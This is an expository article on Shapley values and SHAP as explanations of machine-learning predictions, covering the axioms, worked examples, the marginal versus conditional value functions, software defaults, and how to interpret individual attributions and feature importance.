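# Shapley values as explanations of machine-learning predictions: the mean prediction as zero point, signed averages, and mean absolute values as feature importance

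## Predictions, features and the Shapley value

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a jointly earned total among the parties who earned it. In machine learning, analysts use them to explain models' predictions. The parties are then the model's input features (the columns of a data table, such as a patient's age or blood pressure), and the total is the difference between one prediction and the model's mean prediction. Each feature's share of that difference, called its attribution, can be positive or negative and is in the units of the prediction. Most practitioners know the method as SHAP, the name of a 2017 proposal and of the software that grew out of it.

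Attributions describe one prediction at a time. To describe a whole model, practitioners average them over many rows of data. Each feature's signed attributions normally average to zero, so practitioners usually average the absolute values instead and call the result feature importance. How much we can conclude from those averages depends on what the individual attributions measure.

### One prediction and the whole model

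A trained regression model is a function that takes a row of feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, such as a house price or a risk score. In the simplest case, the function is linear and its predictions are easy to explain. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, start from the model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, where both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Both features average zero, so the mean prediction is 4. A feature's contribution is its coefficient times its difference from its average, $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$. For the row $(\tfrac12, \tfrac13)$, this gives +1 for the first feature and −1 for the second. The prediction equals the mean, 4, because the two contributions cancel.

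Since the two features have the same spread, the second, with coefficient −3, moves predictions more across the data as a whole than the first, with coefficient 2. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) calls this kind of explanation global, and calls an explanation of a single prediction individualized. A doctor who wants to know why a patient scored 90 needs an individualized explanation, while an auditor who wants to know which features move the scores in general needs a global one. Software for tree-based models has long offered global measures, which don't explain a single patient's score. They count how often the trees split on a feature, or measure how much those splits reduce the training error or how much the error grows when someone shuffles the feature's values.

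In a linear model, a feature's contribution is easy to calculate because it does not depend on the other features. In most models of practical interest it does, so we can miss contributions if we vary one feature at a time, hold the rest fixed, and compare the prediction with its average under that variation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with a model that returns 1 if either of two yes-or-no features is 1. When both are 1, varying either one changes nothing because the other still guarantees a 1, so neither gets credit. But if all four possible inputs are equally likely, the mean prediction is 3/4, which leaves the remaining 1/4 of this prediction unexplained. Štrumbelj and Kononenko solve this by considering every subset of features, which gives each feature 1/8.

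### Dividing a joint payoff

Game theory has had a tool for this since 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published "A value for n-person games", on what each player can expect from a game in which groups may cooperate. The game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the amount $v(S)$ each coalition $S$ of players can secure on its own, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ for the empty coalition. The task is to divide $v(N)$, the amount all players can secure together, into shares $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$.

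*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) includes an example about a market in gloves. Each player owns a left or a right glove; a pair sells for one dollar and odd gloves are worthless. Suppose one player has a left glove and two have right gloves. The players arrive in random order, and each receives whatever his arrival adds to the worth of the group already present. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar unless he comes first, so his expected share is 2/3 of the dollar. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only if he comes second, straight after the left glove, which happens in one order out of six, so his expected share is 1/6. The owner of the scarce glove gets most of the dollar, but the other two still get something. Shapley points out that under pure competition the price of a right glove would fall to zero.

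In symbols, write $P_i(O)$ for the players who precede player $i$ in the order $O$. The Shapley value is the average over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \Big[ v\big(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(O)\big) \Big].$$

Many orders put the same set of players ahead of $i$ and so give the same term. Collecting them produces the formula in its more common form:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big].$$

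The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ in a random order. The members of $S$ can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ different orders, and the remaining players can arrive after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single predecessor and 1/3 for the pair. The left glove's Shapley value is therefore $\tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac23$, as before. The weights of all coalitions of a given size sum to $1/n$, because player $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any position.

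The random queue is a convenient way to calculate. The argument for dividing the payoff like this, and in no other way, rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns, $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
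- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each, $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, reproduces Shapley's original three axioms. One of them covers both efficiency and the null player by requiring the members of any group $T$ that accounts for all the worth in the game to divide exactly $v(T)$ among themselves. If player $i$ adds nothing, then $N$ and $N$ without $i$ are both such groups and have the same worth, so nothing is left over for $i$.

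Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Any game is a sum of simple games, one for each coalition $T$, in which a coalition receives a fixed amount $c_T$ if it includes all of $T$ and nothing otherwise. In each simple game, the players outside $T$ are null and get zero. The players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share $c_T / |T|$. By additivity, a player's value in the original game is the sum of their shares in the simple games, so only one division satisfies all four. The amount $c_T$ is the interaction of $T$, which is what its members produce together beyond what the smaller groups within $T$ already produce. Štrumbelj and Kononenko built their explanations from these interactions. They split each interaction equally among the features involved and then proved that the result is the Shapley value. In the either-or example, knowing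 either feature alone raises the expected output by 1/4 and knowing both also raises it by 1/4, so the interaction is −1/4. Each feature gets 1/4 minus half of 1/4, or 1/8.

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify as a matter of fairness, but the uniqueness proof depends on it. It also has a practical use in explaining predictions. Many models are sums of hundreds of small trees, and additivity lets an analyst explain each tree separately and add the results.

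### Fever and cough

Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a small regression tree, Model B, which predicts a risk score from two yes-or-no features, Fever and Cough. The tree splits on Cough first and then on Fever. A patient with both symptoms scores 90, one with only a cough scores 10, and one with only a fever or neither symptom scores 0. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the mean prediction is $(90 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 25$.

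To turn this into a game, we treat the features as players and define the value function $v(S)$ as the model's average score when only the features in $S$ are known. There is more than one way to treat a feature as unknown, but the usual ways agree here because the two symptoms are independent. With no features known, $v(\varnothing)$ is the mean prediction of 25, whereas in Shapley's games it is zero. By efficiency, the attributions therefore sum to the prediction minus 25.

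Consider the patient with both symptoms, whose score lies 65 points above the mean. Patients with a fever score 90 or 0, depending on whether they cough, so knowing only the fever gives an expected score of 45. Patients with a cough score 90 or 10, so knowing only the cough gives 50. There are two orders in which to reveal the symptoms:

- Fever first: the expected score goes from 25 to 45 and then to 90. Fever adds 20 and Cough adds 45.
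- Cough first: the expected score goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90. Cough adds 25 and Fever adds 40.

Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives $(20 + 40)/2 = 30$ for Fever and $(45 + 25)/2 = 35$ for Cough. The same calculation for the other three patients gives the rest of the table.

| Patient | Expected score, only Fever known | Expected score, only Cough known | Prediction | Fever attribution | Cough attribution | Prediction minus 25 |
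|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 45 | 50 | 90 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Fever only | 45 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −35 | −25 |
| Cough only | 5 | 50 | 10 | −30 | 15 | −15 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −15 | −25 |

The rows add up as efficiency requires: $30 + 35 = 65$, $10 - 35 = -25$, $-30 + 15 = -15$ and $-10 - 15 = -25$.

The patient in the second row has a fever and no cough. Fever gets +10, even though the tree returns 0 for every patient without a cough. If we learn about the fever first, the expected score rises by 20, because the patient might also have a cough. If we already know there is no cough, learning about the fever adds nothing. The average of the two changes is 10. The attribution therefore measures how much learning about the fever shifts the expected score, averaged over what else we might already know. It does not measure the effect of removing the fever, which would leave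 this patient's score unchanged. The patient in the first row also has a fever, but there Fever gets +30. In a linear model, the two attributions would be the same.

These numbers can be checked by additivity, since the tree is the sum of two simpler models. One returns 80 when both symptoms are present, and the other returns 10 when there is a cough. For the patient with both symptoms, the first model predicts 80 and has a mean of 20, and by symmetry the two features split the 60 points evenly. The second model doesn't use Fever, so Cough gets the whole difference between the model's prediction of 10 and its mean of 5. The totals are again 30 for Fever and 35 for Cough. A notebook in the SHAP documentation runs the software on a tree of the same shape, with both effects set to 1, and gets 0.875 and 0.375 for the row where both features are present. The joint effect contributes 0.375 of the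 0.875, and the extra effect contributes 0.5. Multiplying the joint part by 80 and the extra part by 10 gives 35 for Cough and 30 for Fever.

Lundberg and colleagues designed the example to show the problem with using a single order. An older technique for trees, the Saabas method, follows the patient from the root of the tree to a leaf and credits each feature with the change in expected score at its split. Model B splits on Cough first, so Cough gets 25 and Fever gets 40, even though Cough affects the score in the same way as Fever and also adds 10 points of its own. Model A is the same tree without the extra 10 points, but it splits on Fever first. Cough's Saabas credit falls from 40 in Model A to 25 in Model B, although Model B responds more strongly to coughs. Its Shapley attribution rises from 30 to 35.

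### How the idea reached machine learning

Štrumbelj and Kononenko, both at the University of Ljubljana, first compared subsets of features by retraining the model without the missing ones. In their 2010 paper, they instead averaged the existing model's output over possible values of the missing features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so they estimated the average over feature orders from a random sample. The 2013 paper extended the work on classifiers to include regression and reported a controlled experiment with 122 participants, whose results suggested that the explanations helped people understand a model.

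Lundberg and Lee (2017) later proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They had tried out the argument the year before in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which extends the Ljubljana method. They list three earlier methods that apply Shapley values to predictions. Their contribution was to notice that six existing explanation methods, several with no apparent link to game theory, all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature, and to prove that only one method of this form, the Shapley value, has three properties. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, requires the constant and the attributions to sum to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's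 attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The Saabas method violates consistency in the fever example.

Speed probably did as much for SHAP's adoption as the uniqueness theorem did. Calculating Shapley values directly for an ensemble of trees takes time that doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and colleagues found an exact algorithm, Tree SHAP, whose running time grows only with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth. Developers added it to XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for building such models. Analysts could then get attributions for every row of a large dataset, along with the averages reported as feature importance. However, the theorem doesn't settle which value function to use, that is, how to define the model's prediction when a feature is missing.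 Lundberg and Lee prove only that there is one right way to divide the score after someone has made that choice.

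## What it means to leave a feature out

A trained model needs a value for every feature. Model B, for example, cannot score a patient whose cough is unknown, because its first split is on Cough. But the Shapley formula requires a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the features, so whoever computes the attributions must choose a value function $v$, which determines what to put in the columns outside $S$.

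The axioms leave that decision open. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several methods based on the same uniqueness theorem and find that their attributions differ widely, so in their view the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. In most real data, unlike in the fever example, the features depend on one another, so the choice of value function changes the attributions.

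### Four value functions

Let $x$ be the row we want to explain and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$. For another row $b$, the spliced row $(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $b$.

The simplest value function uses a single baseline row:

$$v_b(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

The attributions then sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference from the baseline's prediction instead of from the mean prediction. They depend heavily on $b$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that includes gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of zero if the data code men as 0, because his value equals the baseline, but −10 in an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. Being able to choose the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest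 explaining a refused loan against a baseline that shares the applicant's age, so that age gets an attribution of zero and the explanation focuses on things the applicant can change.

The marginal version averages over all $m$ rows $b^1, \dots, b^m$ of the background data:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} f(x_S, b^k_{\bar S}) \approx E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The values of the unknown features all come from the same background row, so these features keep their dependence on each other and lose only their dependence on the known features. Drawing each unknown feature separately would be a different rule. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of a model $f = x_1 x_2$ with two features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The mean prediction is 1/2, but separate draws would give 1/4.

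The marginal value function is the average of the $m$ single-baseline value functions, so by additivity the marginal attributions are averages of single-baseline attributions:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \phi_i(v_{b^k}).$$

For the patient with both symptoms, who scores 90, we can compute the attributions against each of the four kinds of patient in turn.

| Baseline patient | Baseline's score | Fever attribution | Cough attribution |
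|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Cough only | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 25 | 30 | 35 |

The last line gives the same attributions as before. Fever's 30 points are an average over comparisons in which it gets anywhere from 0 to 80 points. For example, in the comparison with a patient who has only a cough, fever is the only difference, so it gets all 80 points.

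The conditional version uses only combinations of features that actually occur:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

This is the average prediction among rows that share the known values of $x$. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with this formula in 2017. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal version, which gives the same value when the features are independent.

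The tree rule works only for trees. Lundberg and colleagues start at the root and move down. Where a node splits on a known feature, they follow the branch that $x$ belongs to. Where it splits on an unknown feature, they follow both branches and weight each by its share of the training rows. If $r_j$ is the number of training rows that reached node $j$, and $a$ and $b$ are now the two nodes below it, the value of node $j$ is

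$$g(j) = \begin{cases} \text{the leaf's prediction} & \text{if } j \text{ is a leaf,} \\ g(\text{the branch } x \text{ takes}) & \text{if } j \text{ splits on a feature in } S, \\ \dfrac{r_a}{r_j}\, g(a) + \dfrac{r_b}{r_j}\, g(b) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and $v(S)$ is the value of the root. The rule needs no background data, since the fitted tree already stores the counts.

Lundberg and colleagues present the tree rule as an estimate of the conditional version, but it can be far off when features are dependent. Suppose the two symptoms tend to occur together: 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. Model B's mean prediction is now 37, so its prediction for the patient with both symptoms is 53 points above the mean.

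| Value function | Expected score, only Fever known | Expected score, only Cough known | Fever attribution | Cough attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 45 | 50 | 24 | 29 |
| Conditional | 72 | 74 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Tree rule, Cough at the root | 45 | 74 | 12 | 41 |
| Tree rule, Fever at the root | 72 | 50 | 37.5 | 15.5 |

When only Cough is known, the tree rule follows the cough branch and weights the two branches of the fever split by the share of patients in each. Four in five of the patients who reached that split have a fever, so the rule gives the conditional result, 74. When only Fever is known, the rule reaches the Cough split first. It weights the two branches equally, as if fever carried no information about cough, and gives the marginal result, 45. The last line is for a tree that gives every patient the same score as before but splits on Fever first. In that tree, the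 larger attribution goes to Fever instead of Cough.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) reports the same tendency in a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. The tree rule roughly matched the marginal version but gave more credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on such features early. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked what the rule assumes about the data, Lundberg replied that it assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

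### Credit for an unused feature

The difference between the marginal and conditional versions is clearest in a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation $r$. The mean prediction is 0. Knowing $x_1$ determines the prediction, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = x_1$ in both versions. The versions differ only in $v(\{2\})$, the expected prediction given only the unused feature.

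In the marginal version, $x_1$ comes from the background data regardless of $x_2$, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. The attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12 (x_1 - 0) = x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 (0 - 0) + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_1) = 0.$$

In the conditional version, $x_2$ is evidence about $x_1$. For normal variables with these means and variances, $E[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = r x_2$, so $v(\{2\}) = r x_2$ and

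$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12 (x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12 (x_1 - r x_2) = x_1 - \frac{r x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12 (r x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_1) = \frac{r x_2}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ and the row $(1, 1)$, the conditional version gives 0.6 to the first feature and 0.4 to the second, which the model never uses. For the row $(0, 2)$, the prediction equals the mean, yet the attributions are −0.8 and +0.8. In both versions, each feature's attributions average zero over the whole population. But the conditional version gives the unused feature a positive importance score, because the absolute values of its attributions average more than zero.

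This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which applies only to players who add nothing to $v$. In the conditional game, $x_2$ adds something because learning it shifts the expected prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi propose a stronger requirement, which they call Dummy, under which a feature that never changes $f$ must get zero. The single-baseline and marginal versions satisfy it, as does the tree rule, since a tree that doesn't use a feature has no split on it.

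### The function or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the case for the marginal version in terms of cause and effect. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number that someone feeds into the model. In the world, a person's weight and blood pressure may affect each other or share a cause. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output and nothing else does, so we can change one entry and leave the others alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets instead of observing it,

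$$E\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

with $Y$ the model's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, and it requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right quantity from the start and that the formula it approximates was the mistake. They wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

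Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that $v(S)$ should be close to the prediction we would expect if we knew only the features in $S$. Someone who knows a patient's weight also knows something about the patient's body mass index (BMI), and the conditional expectation uses this knowledge to give the best guess of the prediction, as measured by squared error. Features in real data are very rarely independent, so Aas and colleagues warn that the marginal version can give completely wrong answers even for a linear model.

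Both groups ran accuracy tests, but these can't settle the dispute because each group measured accuracy against the kind of attribution it had already chosen. Janzing and colleagues fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data and compared each version with the linear contributions $\beta_j(x_j - E[X_j])$. Those are the marginal attributions, so any credit the conditional version moves between dependent features counts as error. Aas and colleagues took the conditional attributions as the truth. In their test with a linear model and three normal features, all their alternatives came closer to these than the marginal version did once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

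The most serious objection to the conditional version is that it can't tell us which features the model uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this with health survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. BMI was not an input to the model. When they included it in the explanation anyway, the conditional version gave it credit and gave the other features relatively less, so the attributions depend on which unused features the analyst includes.

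Even the sign of a conditional attribution can mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f = 100x + y$ for two features that are each 0 or 1, where the combinations $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally common and $(0,0)$ never occurs. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x = 1$ raises the prediction from 100 to 101. But the conditional attribution of $y$ falls from about +16 to about −8, because $y = 0$ guarantees that $x = 1$, while $y = 1$ also occurs with $x = 0$.

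The marginal version has a different weakness, which is that it runs the model on spliced rows that may never occur. A splice can combine one person's weight with another's BMI, and the model's output for that row may be arbitrary because no training row constrained it. Frye and colleagues built a test where the right explanation is known. Each row had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden yes-or-no value, except that in 1% of rows the first five were readings of the opposite value. A model that detects unusual rows found these outliers without error. A correct explanation should give those five features the five largest attributions. The marginal version failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version failed far less often. Splicing an ordinary row with one that has the other hidden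 value produces a new outlier, so the marginal version compares real outliers with artificial ones.

Frye and colleagues also show that a developer could exploit this weakness. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for the two networks. The retrained network could do without the sex column because other features carry enough information about sex.

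I would not call that zero false as a description of the function, because altering the entry for sex no longer changes the output much.

It would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that the network treats men and women alike. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite error, in which the conditional version gives credit to a protected feature that the model ignores, and the auditor concludes that the model responds to it.

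In the two-feature example with $r = 1$, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ return the same prediction for every row that can occur. The marginal version gives all the credit to the first feature in $f$ and to the second in $g$, while the conditional version splits it equally between the features in both models. The difference between $f$ and $g$ matters to someone who wants to know what would happen if a single entry changed, but not to someone who only cares how the model treats real cases.

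### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they give an example of each. The first concerns loan applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced as many as ten of them, one after another, with their mean values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen because their model was linear in the log odds of default, so setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly its marginal attribution.

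In the second, more informative example, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attributions, because the lasso had dropped some of the true causes. But marginal attributions did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional attributions took six hours.

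This seems the right way to resolve most of the dispute, and it favours the marginal version in more than half of cases. Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most uses, where the aim is to explain the model itself. The conditional version is worth its drawbacks when the question is what information the predictions reflect, as when checking them for a hidden dependence on sex.

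### What current software computes

The tree explainer in SHAP computes the marginal version if the user supplies background data, and the tree rule if not. This has been the default since version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes*. Two analysts can therefore get different attributions for the same model from the same package because only one of them supplied background data. For other kinds of models, SHAP's Kernel explainer computes the marginal version by filling in missing features from the background data, and the R package kernelshap does the same. The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python package, uses the tree rule unless the user asks for the marginal version.

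Users have to choose the conditional version deliberately. Aas and colleagues released their methods as the R package shapr, which now has a Python counterpart, shaprpy. For linear models, SHAP offers a conditional option that assumes the features are jointly normal.

### Estimating the conditional version

The conditional version is harder to compute because few other rows, if any, share the exact values of the row being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which every value in the row is unique in the data. Knowing any one feature's value then identifies the row, so the first feature in an order gets the whole difference between the prediction and the mean prediction. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share of that difference, whatever the model does.

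Analysts avoid this problem by modelling the dependence. Aas and colleagues either assume a distribution, such as the normal, or give more weight to training rows that resemble the known values. Another method estimates $v(S)$ directly by fitting a regression that predicts $f(x)$ from the features in $S$ alone, with the smallest squared error. Fitting a separate regression for every subset tends to be accurate, but eight features require 254 regressions, which rules out regression models that are slow to train.

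*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids the retraining by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new table's rows as input and predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, so the same network works for every subset of features. Olsen and Christensen tested it on simulated data with eight normally distributed features and strong interactions, where they could calculate the true conditional attributions. Methods that assume a normal distribution did best, as expected, but got notably worse when the distribution changed. TabPFN beat the simpler separate regressions, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 between neighbouring features it also beat methods that learn to generate the missing values.

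On Olsen and Christensen's simulated and real datasets, TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases. It did best when the model being explained was smooth. When the model was not smooth, TabPFN was slightly less accurate than tree-based estimators but ran in a fraction of the time. The number of feature subsets still doubles with every added feature, so Olsen and Christensen used only datasets with few enough features to evaluate every subset.

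## Why attributions are measured from the mean prediction

The marginal version, the conditional version and the tree rule give different values when only some of a row's features are known. When every feature is known, all three return the model's prediction, so $v(N) = f(x)$. When no feature is known, all three return a mean prediction, taken over the background data for the marginal version, the whole population for the conditional version, and the training rows for the tree rule.

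The attributions have to account for the distance between these two extremes. Suppose we reveal the features of a row one at a time. The expected prediction starts at $v(\varnothing)$ and ends at $v(N)$, so the changes along the way add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ in any order. Averaging over all orders leaves that sum unchanged:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing) = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

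The first equality is the efficiency axiom and holds for any value function, but the second holds only because we fill in unknown features by averaging over data. This treatment of missing features makes the mean prediction the zero point, though the axioms also allow a different one.

Lundberg and Lee call $E[f(X)]$ the base value and describe it as the prediction we would make "if we did not know any features". The mean is a sensible guess then, because no other constant has a smaller average squared distance from the model's predictions. If we measured error by absolute distance instead, the best guess would be the median.

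The mean prediction can differ from the prediction for an average row, though the two are easy to confuse. If $f(x) = x^2$ and $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the average row is $x = 0$, where the model predicts 0, but the mean prediction is 1/3. The average row therefore gets an attribution of −1/3.

The mean prediction also depends on which rows make up the background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the choice of those rows as part of the definition of the attributions. To save time, analysts sometimes replace the background data with a few weighted cluster centres. This changes the quantity being estimated, so a longer calculation won't necessarily make the attributions match those based on all the rows.

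### The linear case

In a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, we can work out the attributions by hand. In the marginal version, known features keep their values and unknown features contribute their averages:

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j E[X_j].$$

Adding feature $i$ to $S$ replaces $\beta_i E[X_i]$ with $\beta_i x_i$ and changes nothing else. The difference is the same for every $S$, and the Shapley weights sum to one, so the difference is also the attribution:

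$$\phi_i = \beta_i \,(x_i - E[X_i]).$$

Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this the feature's situational importance, which is what the feature contributes at its present value minus its expected contribution. For the marginal version, the formula holds whether or not the features are dependent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Aas and colleagues prove the same formula for the conditional version, but only for independent features. When features are dependent, learning one of them also shifts the expected values of the others, so the difference varies with $S$.

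To see what happens to the intercept, we can rearrange the value function, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) does:

$$v(S) = \Big[\beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j E[X_j]\Big] + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j (x_j - E[X_j]).$$

A linear model's prediction can be written as $\left[\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j E[X_j]\right] + \sum_j \beta_j (x_j - E[X_j])$, where the bracket is the mean prediction and the terms of the second sum are the attributions. The intercept $\beta_0$ appears only in the bracket, so adding 100 to every prediction raises the mean by 100 and leaves every attribution unchanged. Lundberg and Lee's version of the formula gives the constant as the intercept alone. That constant and the attributions add up to the prediction only if $\sum_j \beta_j E[X_j] = 0$, for example because every feature averages zero.

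Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, meets this condition when both features are uniform between −1 and 1. For the row $(\tfrac12, \tfrac13)$, the attributions were 1 and −1. We can keep the same model and row but draw $x_1$ from a different range.

| Range of $x_1$ | Mean of $x_1$ | Mean prediction | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
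| −1 to 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

With the coefficient of $x_1$ fixed at 2, a value of 1/2 has an attribution of zero when $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1, because it is average. If the range extends to 2, the same value is below average, so its attribution is negative.

### Reading a single attribution

The sign of an attribution shows whether the feature's value raises or lowers the prediction relative to the reference. It does not show whether larger values of the feature raise predictions. In the first line of the table, $x_2$ has an attribution of −1 at 1/3, but it would have +1 at −1/3, although its slope is −3 at both points. The sign also doesn't show whether the prediction is above or below the mean, since other features may outweigh this one.

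An attribution equals the effect of changing the feature only when the model is linear and the feature moves from its mean to its actual value. For any other change in a linear model, we need the coefficient. Lowering $x_1$ from 1/2 to −1 lowers the prediction by 3 in all three lines of the table, whether the attribution is 1, 0 or −1.

In a linear model, a feature at its mean gets an attribution of zero, however large its coefficient. Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, give the example $f(x) = 1000x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal. For the row $(0, 1)$, the attributions are 0 and 1. They consider this misleading, and it would be if we read the zero as a measure of how much the model relies on $x_1$. But the attributions correctly explain why this prediction is 1 instead of the mean prediction, 0.

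When features interact, even a feature far from its mean can get zero. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, consider $f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3, the marginal attribution of the first is

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1 x_2 - 0.3.$$

For the row $(1, -0.7)$, this is $1 - 0.7 - 0.3 = 0$. $x_1$ raises the prediction on its own and lowers it through the interaction, and the two effects cancel. But with $x_2$ held at −0.7, the prediction falls by 0.4 for every unit that $x_1$ rises. An analyst who saw only this row's attributions would miss that. Plotting the attributions of $x_1$ for many rows would show that the feature matters.

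Cancellation can also occur among the background rows, because a marginal attribution is an average of comparisons with single rows, and these can have opposite signs. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example from a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an attribution of only 3, while temperature had 47. But in more than 60% of the comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in absolute value. Some hours in the background data are busier than the one they explained and others are quieter, so the average was close to zero. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the comparisons before relying on their mean.

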